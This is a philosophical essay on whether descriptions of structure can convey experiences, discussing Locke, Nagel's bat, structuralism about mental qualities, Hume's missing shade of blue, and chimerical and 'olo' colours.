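# Can a description of structure convey an experience the describer has never had? Nagel's bat and later cases

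## The question and its terms

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a description can convey an experience to someone who has never had it. Locke gave an early example in *An essay concerning human understanding*, at the end of the seventeenth century. A blind man had worked hard to learn what the names of light and colours meant, with help from books and friends, and boasted that he understood what scarlet was. When a friend asked him to explain, he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

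Locke meant it to sound absurd when his blind man likened scarlet to the sound of a trumpet, but the comparison was perhaps partly right. Scarlet stands out among the reds somewhat as a trumpet stands out in an orchestra. A sighted person can understand the comparison, but the blind man had still not learned how scarlet looks.

Locke argued that no description could give a man born blind the idea of a colour. For Locke, a definition explains one word using several others that are not synonyms for it. Each word stands for a part of the idea, so a definition cannot convey what he called "simple ideas", such as colours and tastes, which have no parts. A speaker can explain "rainbow" to someone who knows the colours but has never seen a rainbow, by giving the shape, size and order of the bands. The same explanation, however exact, will fail with a man born blind. Learning the physical cause of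 light would not help him either. If light were a stream of little globules striking the eye, he could understand all about the globules and still have no idea of light.

In Locke's rainbow case, the blind man can learn from the explanation that the bands form an arc, that they come in a fixed order, and even which colour names go with which bands. Locke did not count this as understanding the word "rainbow", and he overlooked that it is clearly some sort of knowledge about what sighted people see.

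In the best-known modern version of the problem, Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that no human can grasp what a bat's sonar is like for the bat. One reply is that Nagel, like Locke, has the wrong sort of description in mind. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, argues that the qualities of experience seem impossible to describe only when we try to describe them one at a time. If we compare a quality with others, he says, describing it becomes straightforward, even to someone who has never had it. Locke also allowed that someone who has never eaten pineapple can get nearer to its taste by hearing which familiar tastes it resembles, but he thought that this only calls up those other tastes, which are "still very different from the true taste of that fruit itself". Whether Locke and Rosenthal disagree depends on what it means to convey an experience.

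### Four terms

A *mental quality* is the property of a perception or sensation that differs between, say, seeing red and seeing green. Seeing a ripe tomato and seeing a lime differ in mental quality, and probably in other ways too, since the lime has a different shape. Rosenthal identifies these qualities by their role in perception, so the quality of a perception of red is the property that enables the perceiver to pick out red things. He also holds, in *Qualities and Consciousness* and elsewhere, that mental qualities can occur without being conscious. His evidence includes priming, in which a stimulus that a person does not notice affects a later response, and forced-choice tests, in which people who report perceiving nothing still have to pick an answer. Byrne, in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, denies that there are any mental qualities as Rosenthal conceives of them. But on anyone's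 view, seeing a tomato differs in some respect from seeing a lime, so the discussion can start from that difference.

*What it is like* means how an experience is for the one who has it. A dentist may know more than the patient about the cause of a toothache, but the patient is the one who knows what the toothache is like. If Rosenthal is right about unconscious qualities, a perception can have a mental quality even when there is nothing it is like to have that perception, so *what it is like* and *mental quality* are not interchangeable.

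*Structure* is how things relate to each other, whatever the things are. The days of the week follow one another in a cycle of seven. Seven people passing a dish round a table form the same cycle, so the two have the same structure, even though days are nothing like people. In *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, Kleiner (2024) defines a structure as mathematicians do, as one or more sets of elements together with relations or functions on them. He notes that philosophers often use the word for the relations alone, which he finds problematic because nobody can specify a relation without mentioning the things it relates.

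*Echolocation*, or sonar, is perceiving objects by making sounds and listening to the echoes. People can do a crude version. If you clap your hands in a dark room, you can often hear whether the room is bare or full of furniture.

### Putting colours in order

Most people asked to group paint chips by similarity will place orange between red and yellow without being told to. If they continue through yellow, green, blue and purple, they will arrive back at red, so the hues form a ring. Hue is one of the three dimensions of colour experience that Lee and Fink list in *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, along with saturation (roughly, how vivid the colour is) and brightness.

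An arrangement like this is called a *quality space*. A quality's resemblance to the others, or how easily a perceiver can tell it from them, determines its place in the space. Researchers disagree about which measurements to trust when building one.

Even a very small piece of this structure is instructive. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) works through a case with coloured chips. Choose one colour quality as a reference and call it b₀. Then write

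b_i < b_j

exactly when b_j looks closer to b₀ than b_i does. Suppose that b₀ is red. Yellow is less similar to red than orange is, so yellow < orange. The relation is what mathematicians call a strict partial order. No colour comes before itself, and if green < yellow and yellow < orange, then green < orange. The order is "partial" because two colours can tie. Some orange and some purple may be equally similar to red, and then neither comes before the other.

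Suppose someone receives this order without the colour names. She can work out how many chips there are, which ones are close to b₀ and which ones tie, but she cannot tell the orange from the purple that ties with it. More relations, such as the similarity of every chip to every other, would help her do that. It is much less clear that she could learn from any number of relations that b₀ is red.

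### What it can mean to convey an experience

Suppose a hearer has never tasted Vegemite, the dark, salty yeast spread that Australians put on toast. A friend who knows it well draws her a map of tastes, with Vegemite close to soy sauce and stock cubes and far from honey.

The map gives her *structural knowledge*, which is knowledge of how a range of experiences is organised and where this one falls. She can correctly say whether Vegemite is more like soy sauce or honey. The description has completely succeeded in conveying this kind of knowledge, and a better map would only give her more of it.

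*Identifying knowledge* is knowing which quality is meant, so that one can tell it apart from every other quality that might fit the same place on the map. Marmite, a British yeast spread, belongs in much the same region as Vegemite. If the hearer has only the map, she does not know which of the two tastes her friend is describing. The friend could add detail until only Vegemite fitted. It is unclear whether more detail would always exclude every other quality, and the question is hard to settle for colours.

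*Imaginative knowledge* is the ability to imagine an experience, or to recognise it when it comes. The hearer cannot imagine the taste of Vegemite, and she might well not recognise it if she tried a spoonful blindfolded. Even a map so detailed that it fitted only one taste could leave her in this position, so identifying knowledge does not guarantee imaginative knowledge. Someone can also have imaginative knowledge without identifying knowledge. A man who has eaten both spreads from unlabelled jars may be able to imagine each taste and still not know which is Vegemite.

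How much the third failure matters depends on what kind of knowledge we have when we know what an experience is like. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, argued that it is the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience, rather than knowledge of a fact. If so, the friend's description may have left out no facts, just as a good book on swimming may be complete even if its readers still can't swim. If Lewis is wrong, there is a truth about the taste of Vegemite that the description does not contain.

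The hearer can still have some imaginative knowledge. Lewis never tasted Vegemite, but *Knowing what it's like* (2023) defends the minority view that he knew something of what it is like to taste it, because such knowledge can be more or less exact. That seems right for this example, since a hearer who knows soy sauce can imagine a somewhat similar taste. Locke conceded about as much for pineapple.

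But the approximation comes from her own past meals. Someone who has never tasted anything could learn the same structure from the map with the names removed, but could not imagine the taste even approximately. Locke's blind man is in that position with colour. By contrast, a single word can be enough for someone with the relevant experience. Meskin and Robson remark that one can learn the colour of a friend's new car just by being told. Presumably this works so well because the hearer has seen the colour before.

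Once the three kinds of knowledge are separated, Locke and Rosenthal contradict each other less than they seemed to. Locke complains that comparisons do not supply the taste itself, so his complaint is about imaginative knowledge. Rosenthal claims that comparisons are informative and that a quality's location in its space is unique to it. He is right that they are informative, since the map does provide structural knowledge. His claim is more ambitious about identifying knowledge, because it requires that no other quality could occupy the same location.

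### Full and partial structuralism

*Full structuralism* about qualities is the view that relations characterise them completely. On this view, once someone has stated all the relations, no further fact remains about which quality occupies a given place.

*Partial structuralism* holds that a quality's relations to other qualities characterise it only in part. Its place among them is a fact about it, but there may be more to the quality than its place.

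Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, defend a recent version of the full view. They work within integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness whose central conjecture they state as "all quality is structure". They use "structure" to mean the parts of a single experience and the relations among those parts, rather than the likeness of one experience to another. Hendren and colleagues therefore treat a shared pattern of similarities among two people's colours as a necessary condition for their experiences being the same, but not as direct evidence that they are.

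In *Phenomenal Structuralism*, Chalmers (2012) rejects full structuralism. His argument uses Frank Jackson's fictional character Mary, who lives in a black-and-white room and has never seen a colour. Chalmers argues that we could tell Mary any mathematical or structural fact about the state people are in when they look at roses, and she still could not work out what seeing them is like, so some truths about experience do not follow from its structure. Locke similarly remarks in the *Essay* that a child who saw only black and white until he grew up would have no idea of scarlet or green.

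A committed full structuralist will deny that Mary is missing a truth. Chalmers acknowledges this, and thinks Rudolf Carnap, who in the 1920s tried to characterise experiences wholly by their similarities, would have dismissed her supposed new knowledge as meaningless. A structuralist could instead take Lewis's less drastic view that Mary lacks an ability rather than a fact. Chalmers himself gives structure a large role, since he thinks Mary could understand a core part of the science of colour experience without leaving her room, and that human scientists are in the same situation when they study the senses of other animals.

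Researchers can also study structure without taking a side. Lee and Fink separate "ontic" structuralists, who think that structure is all there is to consciousness, from "methodological" ones, who think only that structure is all that scientific methods can reveal about it. Kleiner goes further and holds that researchers can use mathematical spaces to describe experience without committing to either claim. He regards it as an open question how much such tools can capture of what an experience is like, and mentions the experience of being a self as a doubtful case.

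### Having experience, and what it is like

Whether a creature has experience is a separate question from what its experience is like. Blackmore, in *What is it like to be…?*, contrasts a stone with the neighbour's vicious bloodhound. To say the stone is not conscious is to say there is nothing it is like to be the stone. Most people believe there is something it is like to be the dog, and they can be quite sure of this without knowing much about how the street smells to it.

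A quality space bears on what an experience is like but does not settle whether there is any experience. A scanner in a paint shop can measure samples and arrange them by similarity, and its ordering might closely match a customer's, but few people would conclude that colours look some way to the scanner. And if Rosenthal is right that mental qualities can occur unconsciously, the same space describes a person's perceptions whether or not there is anything it is like to have them. Nagel assumed that bats have experience and asked only whether we could know its character, but some of his critics do not accept that assumption.

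## Nagel's bat

In the preface to a reissue of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024) explains that the bat was only a subsidiary step in his argument. He intended the essay, first published in October 1974, as a contribution to the mind-body problem. It criticised *reduction*, the attempt to show that experience is nothing more than some physical process, as lightning is nothing more than an electrical discharge. Philosophers usually attempted reduction to defend physicalism, the view that mental states and events are physical states and events. Nagel meant the bat to help readers see what such attempts leave out.

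Nagel picked bats partly because they are mammals, and few people doubt that they have experience. People are less confident about wasps and flounders. Bats are also strange enough to make the problem vivid, as he knew from the ones that nested in the woodwork of his country house and sometimes ended up indoors. B. A. Farrell had already asked in 1950 what it would be like to be a bat, but dismissed the idea that this was a problem for materialism. In 1971, Timothy Sprigge had proposed that a creature is conscious only if there is something it is like to be that creature.

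### What we can imagine

Nagel holds that for a bat to have experience means that there is something it is like to be the bat. He calls this the *subjective character* of experience. He explains in a note that "what it is like" is not a request for a comparison, so "a bit like hearing" would not answer the question of what sonar is like for the bat.

Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar. They make rapid, high-pitched shrieks, and their brains match the shrieks with the returning echoes. This lets them distinguish distances, sizes, shapes, movements and textures about as precisely as we do by sight, so sonar is clearly a form of perception. But Nagel says it does not operate like any sense of ours, and that we have no reason to suppose it is like anything we can experience or imagine.

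This step is weaker than it looks, because two senses could operate differently and still feel alike to the animals that have them. Having no reason to think two things are alike is also not a reason to think they differ. Some philosophers hold that bat sonar is a kind of hearing, and Nagel himself mentions in a note that blind people can detect nearby objects by a form of sonar, using vocal clicks or the taps of a cane. But suppose he is right that sonar is quite unlike our senses.

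Nagel argues that we cannot learn what it is like to be a bat by imagining ourselves as one. Someone might imagine that she has webbed arms and poor eyesight, flies about at dusk catching insects in her mouth, and spends the day hanging upside down in an attic. On Nagel's view, she is imagining only what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. She has only her own experience to work with, and adding to it, subtracting from it or modifying it will not give her sonar. Even if she could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in her present constitution enables her to imagine what the later stages would be like.

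Lee, in *Objective Phenomenology*, explains more exactly why imagination has limits. We form most of our concepts of experiences by attending to experiences we have had and abstracting from them. We can sometimes go further by extrapolating, perhaps to a noise louder than any we have heard, or by recombining, as when someone who has never seen red while hearing a trumpet imagines the two together. But we can extrapolate only along dimensions we already know and recombine only parts we already have. Even a person who could do all this perfectly would be unable to imagine an experience that was different enough from her own. This seems right for a wholly new sense, though it leaves open whether sonar is one.

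Nagel thinks our conception of the bat's experience remains "schematic". We can describe sonar as a form of three-dimensional forward perception, and we believe that bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. But he thinks each of these experiences also has a specific character that we cannot conceive. In his view, then, we can know a little about the structure of the bat's experience, such as that its perception is three-dimensional, but we cannot imagine what the experience is like.

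A sceptic may say that if nobody can conceive of the specific character of a bat's experience, it has none. In reply, Nagel imagines intelligent bats or Martians studying human beings. They might conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be us, and that they can ascribe to us only general mental states such as perception and appetite. We know they would be wrong, because we know what it is like to be us, and we could be making the same mistake about bats.

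Nagel concludes that there are facts no human language can express. Facts about a bat's experience may be permanently beyond us because the human mind cannot form the concepts they require. He distinguishes these from facts that people simply have not discovered yet. For example, transfinite numbers, which measure infinite collections, would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them.

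### From imagining to conceiving

People can conceive of many things they cannot imagine. Descartes gave the example of a figure with a thousand sides, which nobody can picture clearly enough to tell from one with a thousand and one, though its angles are easy to work out. Similarly, we can reason about Cantor's infinite numbers without being able to picture them. So our failure to imagine a bat's experience of sonar may not prevent us from conceiving of what it is like.

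Nagel answers in a note that nobody can even conceive of the bat's experience without taking up its point of view. A definition can give us the concept of a thousand-sided figure, but we seem to get concepts of experiences by having or imagining them. In another note he distinguishes several kinds of imagination. We imagine seeing a bat by putting ourselves in a state like that of seeing one, and we imagine its hunger by putting ourselves in a state like hunger. He also mentions symbolic imagination but unfortunately declines to explain how it works, even though we use symbols to think about the thousand-sided figure.

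If our concepts of experience do depend on imagination, then we cannot conceive of an experience we cannot imagine, at least with the concepts we have now. Nagel adds this qualification himself, writing, "Or so it seems in our present state of understanding." His essay ends with a proposal for describing experience without imagination. If that could work even in part, an experience we cannot imagine would not be entirely inconceivable.

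Being unable to conceive of something is worse than not knowing it. Lee points out that it may be impossible to find out whether the universe contains a prime number of electrons, although we understand what it would mean for this to be true. On Nagel's view, we lack even this kind of understanding of the bat's experience.

Other critics accept that we cannot imagine the bat's experience but deny that we are missing a fact. This follows from Lewis's view that knowing what an experience is like is an ability. BonJour warns that Nagel's phrase "what it is like" invites such a reply. The phrase can suggest that we lack a feeling "from the inside" rather than knowledge of facts, and a physicalist can reasonably say that nobody should expect a physical theory to supply a feeling.

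In *Nagel's Case Against Physicalism*, Sundström (2002) offers the physicalist roughly this reply. Researchers can presumably find out what a bat's experiences are experiences *of*, and they would then have all the materials anyone could have for understanding what it is like to be a bat. They still could not project themselves into its life, but he calls this a "mere practical shortcoming", like our inability to run as leopards do. The reply depends on the premise that what an experience is of determines what it is like, for which he claims only some plausibility. Without that premise, the comparison with leopards gives the reply little support, because we know how to describe a leopard's way of running completely, but it is disputed whether anyone could do the same for a bat's experience.

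### Points of view

For Nagel, a *point of view* is a type that many creatures can share, so experience is not private to each individual. If a friend stubs her toe, you know well enough what it is like for her, and in that sense he calls facts about experience "perfectly objective". He also calls them subjective, because only someone sufficiently similar to your friend can adopt her point of view and so understand a description of her experience in the first person as well as in the third.

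Lee makes this more precise by treating a point of view as a set of capacities for experience. A fact is subjective if understanding it requires particular capacities of this kind, and objective if it doesn't. On this definition Mary, in her black-and-white room, already shares our point of view on colour, because she could see red even though she never has. The bat is a harder case because humans lack both the bat's experience and the capacity for it.

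Differences in point of view do not depend only on species. Nagel says that the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth is not accessible to him, nor presumably is his to that person. He also treats the differences between creatures as a matter of degree. We understand even other people only partly, and someone who knew what it was like for a blind person to use sonar might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar was like. McGinn reverses the case by imagining Nigel, a nonhuman philosopher who cannot hear variations in pitch as we do. Nigel concludes that he does not know what human hearing is like, though he has some inkling of it because he can hear too.

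Similarity comes in degrees, so it is hard to say how similar two creatures must be for one to imagine what it is like to be the other. Rosenthal raised this difficulty in 1983, and he still finds it unclear whether Nagel can maintain his distinction between subjective and objective facts in light of it. In a long series of creatures running from a human to a bat, each with a slightly more bat-like sense than the one before, each creature could presumably imagine fairly well what it is like to be its neighbour. The human still could not imagine what it is like to be the bat, because the small differences add up, but understanding would not suddenly stop at any point in the series.

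The distinction can hold without a sharp boundary. Some people are clearly bald even though no single hair makes the difference, and a bat may likewise be clearly too far from us even if nobody can say where "too far" begins. But without a sharp boundary, it is difficult to maintain that the bat's experience is simply closed to us. Nagel more or less concedes this when he says that someone who can take up a point of view roughly or partially will have a rough or partial conception.

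We also cannot measure the similarity by comparing a bat's experience directly with our own. We would have to judge it from the bat's behaviour, its nervous system or what it can tell apart, all of which many kinds of creatures could study. So any estimate of how similar the bat's experience is to ours already relies on some objective knowledge about its experience.

### The Martian and the lightning

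Nagel's argument against reduction does not depend on how alike two creatures must be for one to understand the other's experience. Human scientists face no special obstacle in studying a bat's brain, however little they resemble bats, and Nagel remarks that Martian scientists might come to know more about our brains than we do. If facts about experience are accessible from only one point of view, and facts about the brain from many, it is a mystery how the workings of the brain could reveal what the experience is like.

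Nagel uses lightning to show why this is not yet an objection to reduction. A Martian scientist who had no understanding of vision would never grasp the human concept of lightning, or its place in the world as we see it, but she could still understand the electrical discharge. There is more to lightning than the flash, which is only how it appears to us. Science makes progress by relying less on such appearances and more on effects that creatures with other senses could also detect. Nagel thinks of objectivity as a direction in which understanding can move, and he does not assume that it ever reaches a completely objective end point. With lightning, a more objective understanding brings us nearer to the thing itself.

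Nagel argues that a more objective description takes us farther from the real nature of experience. If we remove the bat's viewpoint from what it is like to be a bat, it is hard to see what would be left. Successful scientific reductions suggest the same problem. When physicists identified sound with waves in air, they left out how it sounds to a listener. They could do this because they were explaining the outside world, but a theory of the mind must also account for how it sounds.

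Sundström points out that the bat example is not enough to support this argument. How lightning looks to us is also inaccessible to the Martian, yet lightning reduces to an electrical discharge. Nagel therefore needs a further claim, that it is essential to an experience that there is something it is like to have it. Lightning would still be lightning if nobody saw it, but a pain that felt like nothing to anyone would hardly seem to be a pain. Rosenthal would not accept this claim for mental qualities, since he thinks they can occur unconsciously. Sundström thinks physicalists can answer the point about bats but are less convincing on why there is anything it is like to have an experience at all.

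Sundström also finds a different argument in the same pages of Nagel's essay. Nagel says that if a physiologist looked into the brain of someone viewing the *Mona Lisa* and saw a tiny image of the painting, the physiologist would have no reason to identify that image with the experience. A human physiologist would be no better off here than a Martian, so the argument doesn't depend on similarity of point of view. Sundström replies that the physiologist might be observing the experience without realising it, as someone can observe liquid iron without knowing what it is. Nor should the physiologist expect the experience to look like the painting, just as we don't expect a text about pink pigs to be pink.

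### Two misreadings

Nagel uses the bat to argue that we do not yet understand how physicalism could be true. Readers often take it as an argument that physicalism is false, but Nagel says that conclusion would be a mistake. Similarly, a philosopher before Socrates who was told that matter is energy would have understood the word "is" but had no idea what made the statement true.

We may have evidence that something is true without understanding how it could be. Suppose someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. If she is sure the safe stayed shut, she has reason to believe the butterfly was once the caterpillar, even though she has no idea how. Nagel thinks we have some reason of this sort to believe that sensations are physical processes.

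Tümkaya, in *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's "Challenge" to Physicalism*, goes further and reads Nagel as looking for a way to include consciousness in an objective, scientific account. This fits much of the 1974 essay, but calling him a physicalist now would be an overstatement. In the 2024 preface, he says he believes the physical sciences describe nature incompletely. In a lecture in the same book, he also resists dualism and speculates that an experience and its brain state are the inner and outer aspects of a single state that we have no concept for yet.

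Nagel thinks that scientific understanding should expand beyond theories like those of physics, which rest on shared observation of an external world. He says this in the preface to correct the other misreading, that scientists can learn nothing about experience. In 1973 and 1974 he had long conversations with Donald Griffin, the zoologist known for discovering bat echolocation, who went on to argue that biologists should study animal awareness. Yet Ristau (2024), in a précis of her biography of Griffin, lists Nagel's assertions about "inaccessible" science among the assumptions that held such research back.

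In a published reply, Nagel protests that Ristau seriously misrepresents him. He denies that he ever took a bat's experience to be wholly unknowable, and says that the discoveries she describes are just the kind of result he had hoped for. This is compatible with his 1974 claim that we cannot conceive of the specific character of bat experience if the discoveries give us structural knowledge but not imaginative knowledge.

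### An objective phenomenology

The results that Nagel welcomed in his reply belong to a project he had proposed at the end of the 1974 essay. He suggested setting aside the relation between mind and brain for a while and looking for a more objective way to describe experience itself. This *objective phenomenology*, as he called it, would aim to describe the subjective character of experiences, at least in part, in a form that beings incapable of having those experiences could understand. It would not depend on empathy or imagination.

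Nagel thought that bat sonar would eventually need such a description, but that one could start with humans by developing concepts to explain to a person blind from birth what it is like to see. A teacher might explain that sight presents many distant things at once, that a near object hides whatever is directly behind it, and that colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness. The pupil could follow all of this without imagining what it is like to see.

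Nagel expected the teacher to reach a "blank wall" eventually, but only after expressing much more than we can now, and more precisely. He does not say when this would happen. A natural guess is that it would happen when the pupil asks how red differs from green, apart from their places in the order of colours. A full structuralist would answer that the pupil has by then learned everything there is to learn. Experiments can partly settle how much people born blind can learn about colour.

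Nagel thought analogies such as that between red and the sound of a trumpet were of little use, and that this was clear to anyone who had experienced both. He was more hopeful about "structural features of perception", which might be more accessible to objective description even though something would be left out. He did not develop the suggestion, but Lee has since defended a version of it.

Atkins (2013), in *Toward an objective phenomenological vocabulary*, defends the comparison of scarlet to a trumpet's blare, using terms from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce to argue that the two experiences share a structure. He distinguishes, for example, between how vivid an experience is and how intense its quality is, and he hopes such distinctions will help describe what it is like to be a bat. Even if he is right, the comparison can do little to identify scarlet, because a hearer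 given a description that fits both a colour and a sound cannot tell which of them it describes.

Nagel thought an objective phenomenology could also help us understand our own experience. Our everyday concepts of experience come to us so easily that we may miss things more detached concepts could help us see. Many people with normal sight, for example, have never noticed that hues form a ring. Nagel also guessed that the aspects of experience that can be described this way would be better candidates for physical explanation. If researchers know that hues form a ring, they can look for a brain process with the same arrangement.

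The proposal is hard to reconcile with Nagel's earlier discussion of lightning, where he argued that the less a description depends on the bat's point of view, the farther it takes us from the bat's experience. If a structural description can capture even part of what it is like to be a bat, his argument holds only for the part the description leaves out.

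## Hume's missing shade of blue

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume described a man who has had his sight for thirty years and has seen every colour except one shade of blue. Someone sets out all the other blues in front of him, from the deepest to the lightest. Hume thinks the man will notice a gap, because the two shades on either side of it differ more than any other adjacent pair. He then asks whether the man could supply the missing shade from his own imagination, and answers, "I believe there are few but will be of opinion that he can."

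Noticing the gap is easier than filling it. A paint-shop scanner could find the gap by measuring the samples, and the man needs only structural knowledge to see that a shade is missing. To fill the gap, he has to imagine how that shade looks. He may not even need the samples. If he remembers his blues well enough, a friend could tell him that the missing one lies halfway between two of them. That description would convey a colour exactly to someone who had never seen it, whereas Locke thought comparisons could at best bring a person nearer to a new taste.

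### An exception to Hume's own principle

Hume used *impressions* for sensations and feelings as we have them, and *ideas* for the fainter copies we use in memory and thought. He held that every simple idea copies an earlier impression. Commentators call this the copy principle. Part of his evidence was that we give a child the idea of scarlet by showing her something scarlet.

The missing shade contradicts this principle only if the idea of a shade is simple. Hume argued that each shade produces its own idea, independent of the rest. If neighbouring shades were not different, he reasoned, we could move by tiny steps from one colour to its opposite and would have to call the two colours the same.

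Hume could have avoided the problem by treating a shade as a compound of hue, lightness and saturation. The man has seen this hue in other blues and this lightness in other colours, so he would only be combining familiar parts, as when he pictures a golden mountain. But Hume ruled this out in an appendix to the *Treatise*, where he says that blue and green are more alike than blue and scarlet even though all three are perfectly simple. He may be right that lightness is not a part of a colour, since we cannot picture it alone. Still, we can imagine a colour getting lighter or darker while its hue stays the same, and the man may not need to do more than this.

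Hume instead dismissed the case as "so singular, that it is scarcely worth our observing". He treated it the same way eight years later in the first *Enquiry*, so the dismissal was not a momentary lapse, as Skinner (2014) points out in *David Hume's missing shade of blue*. Nelson (1989) notes that just before conceding the exception, Hume had called the full examination of how ideas relate to impressions the subject of his whole treatise, so it is odd that he cared so little about the exception. The case is also not very singular, since the same thing could happen with a shade of any other colour, a note in a scale or a degree of warmth. *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra* suggests that the case may well show that Hume's empiricism rests on a mistake.

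That seems too strong, because a small amendment would allow for the missing shade. Hume could have said that a simple idea must either copy an impression or lie between ideas that do. A man born blind would still have no idea of blue, since he has no ideas of other colours for it to lie between.

The man may also be unable to do what Hume describes. *Critique of first argument against the thesis* questions whether someone who can tell red from green has a separate idea for every shade he has seen. People often buy the wrong white paint because they can't keep the exact shade in mind on the way to the shop. The man might sincerely report that he had supplied the missing blue when he had only imagined a blue close to it.

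Hume relied on what most people would say, but one could try to test the answer. In *A Test*, Finch (2015) asked seventy-two students to work out the proportions of black and white in greys missing from a series of 236 mixtures. The gaps ranged from two consecutive shades to ten, and on the hardest test four students correctly determined a missing shade. This bears only loosely on Hume's question, because the students had presumably seen many greys before and someone can estimate a proportion without picturing the result. A better test would ask people to pick the missing shade from a set of similar ones, though it would be hard to find anyone who had never seen it.

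### Four ways to form a concept of an experience

Lee thinks the man could perhaps form a concept of the missing shade by *extrapolation*. As the bat example showed, extrapolation works only along dimensions a person already knows. The shade is an especially easy case because the man knows the shades on both sides of it, so "interpolation" would be more exact.

Lee's other three ways are introspection, abstraction and recombination. Introspection may not even provide concepts of all the experiences a person has, since some occur at the edge of attention. Abstraction takes us from a particular experience of red to a general concept of red, but it adds no quality that the experience lacked. Recombination would help Hume's man only if a shade has parts, which Hume denied.

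None of these would give someone a new dimension of experience. Some people may already have one. Macpherson, in *Novel Colour Experiences and Their Implications*, describes a 2010 study of twenty-four women who probably had four types of cone, the retinal cells we use to see colour, instead of the usual three. On each trial the women saw three lights and had to pick the odd one out. Two were a pure orange, and the third was a mixture of red and green that looks identical to most people. One woman could do this reliably and fast.

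Macpherson concludes that this woman's colour experience has an extra dimension. If so, the rest of us are much worse off than Hume's man, because we could put every colour we have ever seen in order and find no gap where hers belonged. But she may just see finer differences among oranges, in which case we might be able to imagine her colours by interpolating.

### Beyond the edge of the range

Some experiences fall between these two cases. They lie along dimensions a person knows, but beyond the range she has experienced. In *Chimerical Colors* (2005), Paul Churchland predicted several colours of this kind and told readers how to see them.

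He used a model by the vision scientists Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson. It begins with S, M and L cones, which respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths of light. The cones feed three kinds of *opponent cell*, each of which rests at 50 per cent of its maximum activity and can go up or down from there. Let S, M and L stand for the activity of the cones in one small area and B for the brightness of its surroundings, each between 0 and 100. The activity of the opponent cells is then:

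blue/yellow = 50 + (L + M)/4 − S/2

green/red = 50 + (L − M)/2

white/black = 50 + (L + M + S)/6 − B/2

A low first number codes for blue and a high one for yellow. The second number runs from green to red, and the third from black to white. Churchland proposes that a colour sensation simply is a set of three such activity levels.

Ordinary surfaces can produce only some of the possible combinations. When the white/black number is 0, the darkest level, all three cones must be at 0, because B cannot be more than 100. The other two numbers must then both be 50, so black, (50, 50, 0), is the only colour that can occur at this level. The model also has many points that are equally dark but have a hue, but normal vision never reaches them.

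Churchland's method is to tire the cells first. If you stare at a yellow circle for twenty seconds, your blue/yellow cells work far above their resting level, and for a short while afterwards they respond too weakly. He puts the loss at 40 points in a similar example with red. With a similar loss here, looking at a black square should produce something like (10, 50, 0) instead of (50, 50, 0). The model therefore predicts an after-image as dark as the darkest black yet clearly bluish. Churchland calls it a *stygian* blue and reports seeing it.

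He predicts "hyperbolic" colours in the same way. Someone who stares at a pale blue-green and then looks at a vivid orange surface should see a more intense orange than any surface could have. The model leaves little or no room for a similar red or green, so attempts to produce them should mostly fail. He also predicts colours that are as bright as white but have a hue, although he grants that we already know these from coloured lamps.

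The predictions are quite detailed. You can also see stygian blue by staring at white and then looking at a saturated blue. The two after-images should start out alike, but as they fade, the one on the black square should lose its blueness and the one on the blue surface its darkness.

Readers who try this at home know what they are supposed to see, so they are not ideal subjects. Churchland warns them to resist an initial temptation to judge the stygian after-image brighter than the black around it. He may be right that this judgment is mistaken, but the warning makes their agreement with him weaker evidence. He acknowledges that individual reactions are not adequate grounds for believing the theory, and says psychologists should test the colours on many people who do not know what to expect.

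The model also has problems. Macpherson reports that staring at red produces a blue-green after-image, not the green one the model implies, and that staring at green produces a magenta one. The opponent cells found in primates don't match the red/green and blue/yellow pairs either. She thinks chimerical colours could still exist, because after-images could make an already vivid colour more vivid even if the colours were paired differently. But she concludes that their existence needs more experimental support.

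Churchland thinks his predictions, if correct, refute the claim that no physical theory could ever predict the specific quality of an experience. The theory does predict that the new colour will be as dark as black and more like blue than like any other hue. But before trying the experiment, most readers probably can't imagine such a colour, and many would call the description contradictory. They know where the colour lies without knowing how it looks. These readers have seen blue and black and know every dimension involved, so this is a problem for extrapolation as an account of what people can actually do.

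The description still gives them more than structural knowledge. If the after-image appears, they can recognise it as the colour Churchland meant, because nothing else they have seen is both that dark and that blue. So they had part of imaginative knowledge, the ability to recognise the colour, even though they could not imagine it beforehand. Mary in her black-and-white room could do all the arithmetic and would know that (10, 50, 0) lies nearer to blue than to yellow, but not what blue or yellow looks like. As Macpherson observes, the model explains only how colours are related, and a completely different set of qualities with the same relations would fit it equally well.

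### Olo

After-images fade within seconds, which makes them hard to measure. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) produced a steady colour outside the normal range. Any natural light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L or S cones, because the wavelengths they respond to overlap. To stimulate only the M cones, the researchers mapped between one and two thousand cones in each subject's eye by type, then tracked the eye's movements while a laser delivered about 100,000 tiny pulses a second to the M cones. They called the resulting colour "olo", for the ratio 0:1:0 of L, M and S activity.

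Five people made 222 colour matches. They looked slightly to one side of a small square, nearly twice as wide as the full moon appears, in which the laser colour alternated with a colour they could adjust. In the decisive comparison, the adjustable colour was light of nearly a single wavelength, the most saturated light in nature. All the subjects in this comparison had to add white to olo before the two would match. Adding white makes a colour less saturated, so olo must have been more saturated than the purest natural blue-green. When the subjects rated saturation from 1 to 4, they always gave olo a 4, while the single-wavelength lights averaged 2.9.

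Three of the five subjects had co-written the paper, and the other two worked in a participating laboratory. This makes their ratings less convincing, but their colour matches are harder to dismiss. On randomly chosen trials, the researchers aimed each pulse two cones away from its target without telling the subjects, who then saw the laser's ordinary colour.

Some vision scientists have denied that olo is new. The NZ Herald reported that John Barbur called it "a more saturated green". In Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), John Mollon describes it as a teal or peacock green and doubts the claim that nobody had seen it before. He suggests that one might match it by tiring the eye with the complementary colour and then looking at a blue-green light, though nobody knows yet whether this would work. The method is essentially Churchland's recipe for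 hyperbolic colours.

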